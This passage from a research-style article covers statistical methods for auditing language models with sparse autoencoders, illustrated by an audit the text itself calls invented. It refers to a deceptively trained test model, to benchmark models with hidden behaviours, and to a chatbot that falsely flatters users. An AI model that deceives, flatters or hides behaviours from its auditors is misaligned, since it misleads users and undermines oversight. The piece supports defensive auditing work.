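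Correcting one bias doesn't guarantee a useful list of features. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post about a deceptive test model, reports 43 latents that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. A comparison with the original model showed that some reflected language patterns that existed before the deceptive training.

To settle the question, researchers would need to change only the ranking. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) provides an example from robotics. It ranks the latents of the same SAE in three ways, by how their activation changes at recurring events, by their average activation near those events, and by their average activation over the whole task. It uses a random selection of active latents as a baseline. An audit could compare rankings in the same way, keeping the list length,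 agent and budget fixed and testing one correction at a time.

| Suspected bias | Uncorrected ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Raw activation | Activation divided by its usual spread on ordinary text |
| Correlation | Effect of removing each latent alone | Effect of removing correlated latents together |
| Search over many latents, the closest parallel to cardinality | Highest scores on one set of prompts | Highest scores confirmed on fresh prompts |

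The researchers should record separately whether each list contains a latent known to drive the hidden behaviour and whether the agent identifies that behaviour. If a correction improves the list but not the agent's success, the remaining problem is the tool-to-agent gap.

Some of the audited models should have no hidden behaviour, to show how often each ranking leads auditors to report one that isn't there. AuditBench can't measure this, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses aren't penalised if the tenth is right.

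The experiment would also have to be large. If runs were independent, it would need about 1,470 runs per ranking to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 35 to 40 percent. AuditBench used 896 per set of tools. Testing every ranking on the same models would reduce the number of runs needed. But more runs on the same models can't show whether the result holds for models with a different architecture or kind of training.

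## How can an auditing tool apply the corrections together?

The order of the corrections matters because each one changes the list passed to the next. A sensible order starts with checks that take little compute, runs them on every latent, and then runs the more compute-intensive experiments on the few that remain. No known auditing tool runs the whole sequence, so the audit below and all its numbers are fictional.

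### An invented audit

A chatbot sometimes tells users that a weak business plan is brilliant. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor samples the chatbot until it gives one flattering answer and one honest one. The SAE has 20,000 latents, including these six.

| Latent | Most active on | True role |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The first token of any prompt | Helps the SAE rebuild a dominant direction |
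| Sailing | Boats and sailing | No consistent effect on flattery |
| Pride | Users who sound proud of their plan | Triggers flattery, with or without Boasting |
| Boasting | Users who praise their own plan | Triggers flattery, with or without Pride |
| Agreement | Users who want the chatbot to agree | Common cause of flattery |
| Savings | Users who have invested their life savings | Strong cause, but active on only 2 percent of prompts |

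The first list ranks latents by how much more active they are on prompts that often draw flattery than on other prompts. The next table shows how these six latents rank against each other after each later step. A dash means the tool has set the latent aside, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to rank it.

| Latent | First list | 2. Dominant direction | 3. Attribution | 4. Null | 5. Joint ablation | 6. Replacement value | 7. Second SAE | 8. Fresh prompts |
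|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sailing | 2 | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |
| Pride | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 (pair) | tied 1 | tied 1 | tied 1 |
| Boasting | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 (pair) | tied 1 | tied 1 | tied 1 |
| Agreement | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | tied 1 | tied 1 | tied 1 |
| Savings | 6 | 5 | 5 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 3 |

### From a question to a shortlist

Step 1 is to state the question, because it determines which score to use. Here the auditor wants to know which latents made the flattering answers more likely than the honest ones, on average over ordinary prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that attribution suits this question, while the gradient alone is better for finding latents that could cause an answer if someone increased their activation. They also advise computing attribution on answers the model itself produced.

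In step 2, the tool checks whether one direction dominates the variance and sets aside the latents aligned with it. This must happen before any scoring because those latents can rank highest by both attribution and ablation.

Step 3 screens the remaining latents by attribution. The score estimates how much the flattering answer's lead in log-probability over the honest answer would shrink if the latent were set to its average. Agreement scores 0.30, Sailing 0.06, Pride 0.05, Boasting 0.04 and Savings 0.03. The tool keeps the top 100 latents.

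In step 4, the tool compares these scores with a null, using the shuffled-label test for a whole search. It randomly swaps which answer in each pair counts as the flattering one. The threshold is 4.8 standard errors, and Agreement (7.5), Pride (6.2) and Boasting (5.7) pass.

Sailing and Savings both score only 1.4. Sailing is active on four of the 100 prompts and changes the flattering answer's lead by +3, +2.5, +1.5 and −1. It makes nautical phrases more likely, and three of the four flattering answers happened to contain more of them. Savings is active on two prompts and adds 1.5 on each. The test can't distinguish a coincidence from a rare cause with so little data, so the tool marks both features as undecided instead of rejecting them.

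### From a shortlist to a tested effect

The tool groups latents in step 5, after the screen, because the full dictionary has too many pairs to compare. Comparing each of the 100 candidates with every latent takes only 2 million comparisons. These include latents that failed the screen, since a perfect duplicate can have an attribution of zero. Pride and Boasting have a correlation of 0.95. Removing both reduces the flattering answer's lead by 0.45, although their attribution scores add up to only 0.09.

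Adding up the scores of single latents can also overstate their joint effect. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites tests on a biology model in which removing two related latents always had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The tool therefore has to ablate the latents together, and it should compare the result with ablating random groups. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing 25 selected latents reduced accuracy on one task to 76.5 percent, while removing random control sets reduced it to 93.4 percent.

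Step 6 repeats the ablation with other replacement values. Using the optimal constant instead of the mean lowers the pair's score from 0.45 to 0.24 and Agreement's score from 0.28 to 0.25. The order of the top two depends on the replacement value, so the tool reports a tie.

For step 7, the auditor trains a second SAE with a different seed. The Agreement and Sailing latents recur, a single latent replaces Pride and Boasting, and Savings has no match. Sailing recurs because the model does represent boats, even though its link to the behavior is a coincidence. A rule that dropped every latent without a match would keep Sailing and remove Savings, which is the real cause.

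Step 8 tests behaviour on prompts the auditor has not used before. The chatbot flatters users on 30 percent of 500 ordinary prompts. The rate falls to 21 percent without Agreement and 19 percent without the pair. The difference between 21 and 19 percent is too small to break the tie.

The undecided latents need to be tested on prompts that activate them, because ablating an inactive latent changes nothing and gives a score of zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that 17 of 22 latents in a deliberately degraded SAE scored exactly zero because they were never active during the test. Removing the Savings latent cuts flattery from 80 to 35 percent on 200 new prompts about life savings, while removing the Sailing latent changes nothing on 200 new prompts about boats.

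Savings ranks third because it accounts for less than one percentage point of flattery over all ordinary prompts. If the question in step 1 had been which latent matters most where it is active, Savings would rank first.

### Where the corrections conflict

Conditional methods can miss redundant causes. For example, a conditional score or a knockoff test on single latents could reject both Pride and Boasting. The tool should therefore group the latents first and then test what each group adds to the latents outside it.

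Strict error control tends to miss rare causes. If a latent is active on $k$ pairs and favours the flattering answer in all of them, swapping the answers gives a p-value of at least $1/2^k$. The latent therefore needs at least 19 such pairs to pass a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 latents. If it is active on 2 percent of prompts, finding 19 takes about 950 ordinary pairs. If the auditor instead picks one latent and then collects fresh pairs that activate it, five are enough to pass a single test at the 5 percent level.

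Filtering out latents near a dominant direction can hide a real effect. In five of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the SAE had one or two latents that lay mostly along that direction and recurred in every run, and the usual filter would remove these too. The filter can also be wrong for other kinds of SAE, such as the GPT-2 SAEs trained with a penalty on large activations, where it would have removed at least 73 percent of the top 50 latents even though nearly all 50 recurred. An auditor can check for a real effect by computing the attribution of the dominant direction itself. If that attribution clearly favours flattering answers, the direction belongs among the candidates.

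Requiring latents to recur across SAEs causes a similar problem, as with Savings. The auditor can keep a latent that only one SAE found, note that fact, and test the latent's direction on new prompts.

### A real attempt, on a physics model

The closest real example of a combined procedure comes from particle physics. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They trained SAEs on the network's activations and fixed their rules before seeing the results. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on a network with random weights and on shuffled activations. The table shows how many latents remained after each requirement.

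| Requirement | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Active on at least 1 in 10,000 particles | 12,211 |
| Removing it affects the output more than controls do | 917 |
| It tracks a known physical quantity better than controls do | 259 |
| It has a match in an SAE with another seed | 37 |
| Its SAE design has a higher overall match rate than the controls | 16 |
| It passes all the tests at a false discovery rate of 5 percent | 0 |

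Requiring a match removed 86 percent of the latents that had passed the first two tests, and training the SAEs on five times as many jets barely helped. But the latents that tracked a jet's mass still carried information as a group. When Neeraj and Sarkar removed all of them, the network's accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 for random groups of similar activation strength. This held for all three SAE designs and all three seeds, even though few individual latents recurred and a tool that accepts only single latents would have returned an empty list.

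Group tests have limits too. Only eight of the twelve group findings from the first seed held up in at least two of the three seeds. The researchers also knew which physical quantities to look for and could group latents by them. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can group latents only by their correlations with each other.

The choice of null also mattered. Neeraj and Sarkar first compared each latent with random directions, most of which probably have little influence on the output. Between 9 and 63 percent of ordinary latents passed this causal test, instead of the intended 5 percent, and 58 candidates passed all three tests. After they replaced the null and checked the new one on control latents, no candidates passed all three. An auditing tool should check that its null gives the expected rate of false alarms before applying it to a suspect model.

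### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

How strict a tool should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose it takes a day to investigate a lead, and missing a real cause would lead to 50 days of work later. Investigating a lead then saves time on average if the lead has more than a 2 percent chance of being real. An auditor looking for a dangerous behaviour before a release is probably in this position, and should keep undecided latents and latents that only one SAE found.

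A false alarm may do more harm if the company would delay a release or permanently edit the model because of it. In that case, the auditor should act only on latents or groups that pass the null test and change behaviour on fresh prompts. One tool can serve both purposes by keeping separate lists of leads and confirmed causes. Savings would be a lead after step 4 and a confirmed cause after step 8. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, from its statistical framework.

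### What each step costs

The table shows roughly how much compute the invented audit takes, measured in forward passes of one text through the network. The estimates assume that the 100 candidates form 80 groups, that ten of these groups reach the later steps, and that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. The estimates for the dominant direction and the second SAE use the amounts of text in Delisle and Tan's experiments.

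| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question | None |
| 2. Check for a dominant direction | 400 passes |
| 3. Attribution for all latents | 600 passes |
| 4. Null | Almost none, because it reuses stored scores |
| 5. Joint ablation of 80 groups | 16,000 passes |
| 6. Each further fixed replacement value, for ten groups | 2,000 passes |
| 7. Second SAE | 39,000 passes to collect activations, plus training |
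| 8. Fresh prompts, for ten groups | More than 5,000 generated and graded answers |

Ablating all 20,000 latents separately would take 4 million passes. Finding the optimal constant takes more compute than using a fixed replacement value. Training the second SAE takes less compute if the auditor has stored the activations used to train the first.

A null can require many random draws if the tool tests each latent separately. Twenty draws are enough for one test at the 5 percent level, but a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 separate tests would require about 400,000. The test in step 4 avoids this because it is a single test of the whole search.

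Asiaee's confidence intervals also let auditors save passes by stopping an experiment early. One type of interval narrows when the results vary little. With it, 102 samples from the names task were enough to confirm that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 recovered at least 90 percent of the model's normal behaviour. Intervals that ignore the variation required 1,875 samples.

### What to report beside each score

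A score is hard to interpret without the choices behind it. For Pride and Boasting, the tool could report the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average fall in the flattering answer's lead when both latents are at the replacement value |
| Replacement value | 0.45 with the mean over ordinary prompts, 0.24 with the optimal constant |
| Null | 0.01 on average for random pairs with similar activation |
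| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.55, using the mean |
| Correlated latents | 0.95 with each other, at most 0.2 with any other latent |
| Candidates searched | 20,000 latents, then 80 groups |

No standard for such reports is in general use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests high-level guidelines, including null baselines, held-out data and several sets of prompts, but warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

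Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that every paper with a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. In their larger survey of 30 papers, the coders found no section on such assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one. A single coder who also searched the main text of ten papers found none either.

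To measure uncertainty about the list as a whole, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests repeating the analysis on at least 100 random resamples of the data. For circuits, it tentatively proposes that any two results should share, on average, more than 80 percent of all the components that appear in either. By that standard, two top-ten lists of latents would need to have at least nine latents in common.

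Free software covers parts of the procedure. Asiaee's code computes the intervals, and the accompanying paper includes a reporting checklist and a correction for searches over many components. Delisle and Tan have released their code and SAEs for the dominant-direction problem. An auditor would still have to write the steps that connect these tools, including those that group latents and run tests on fresh prompts.
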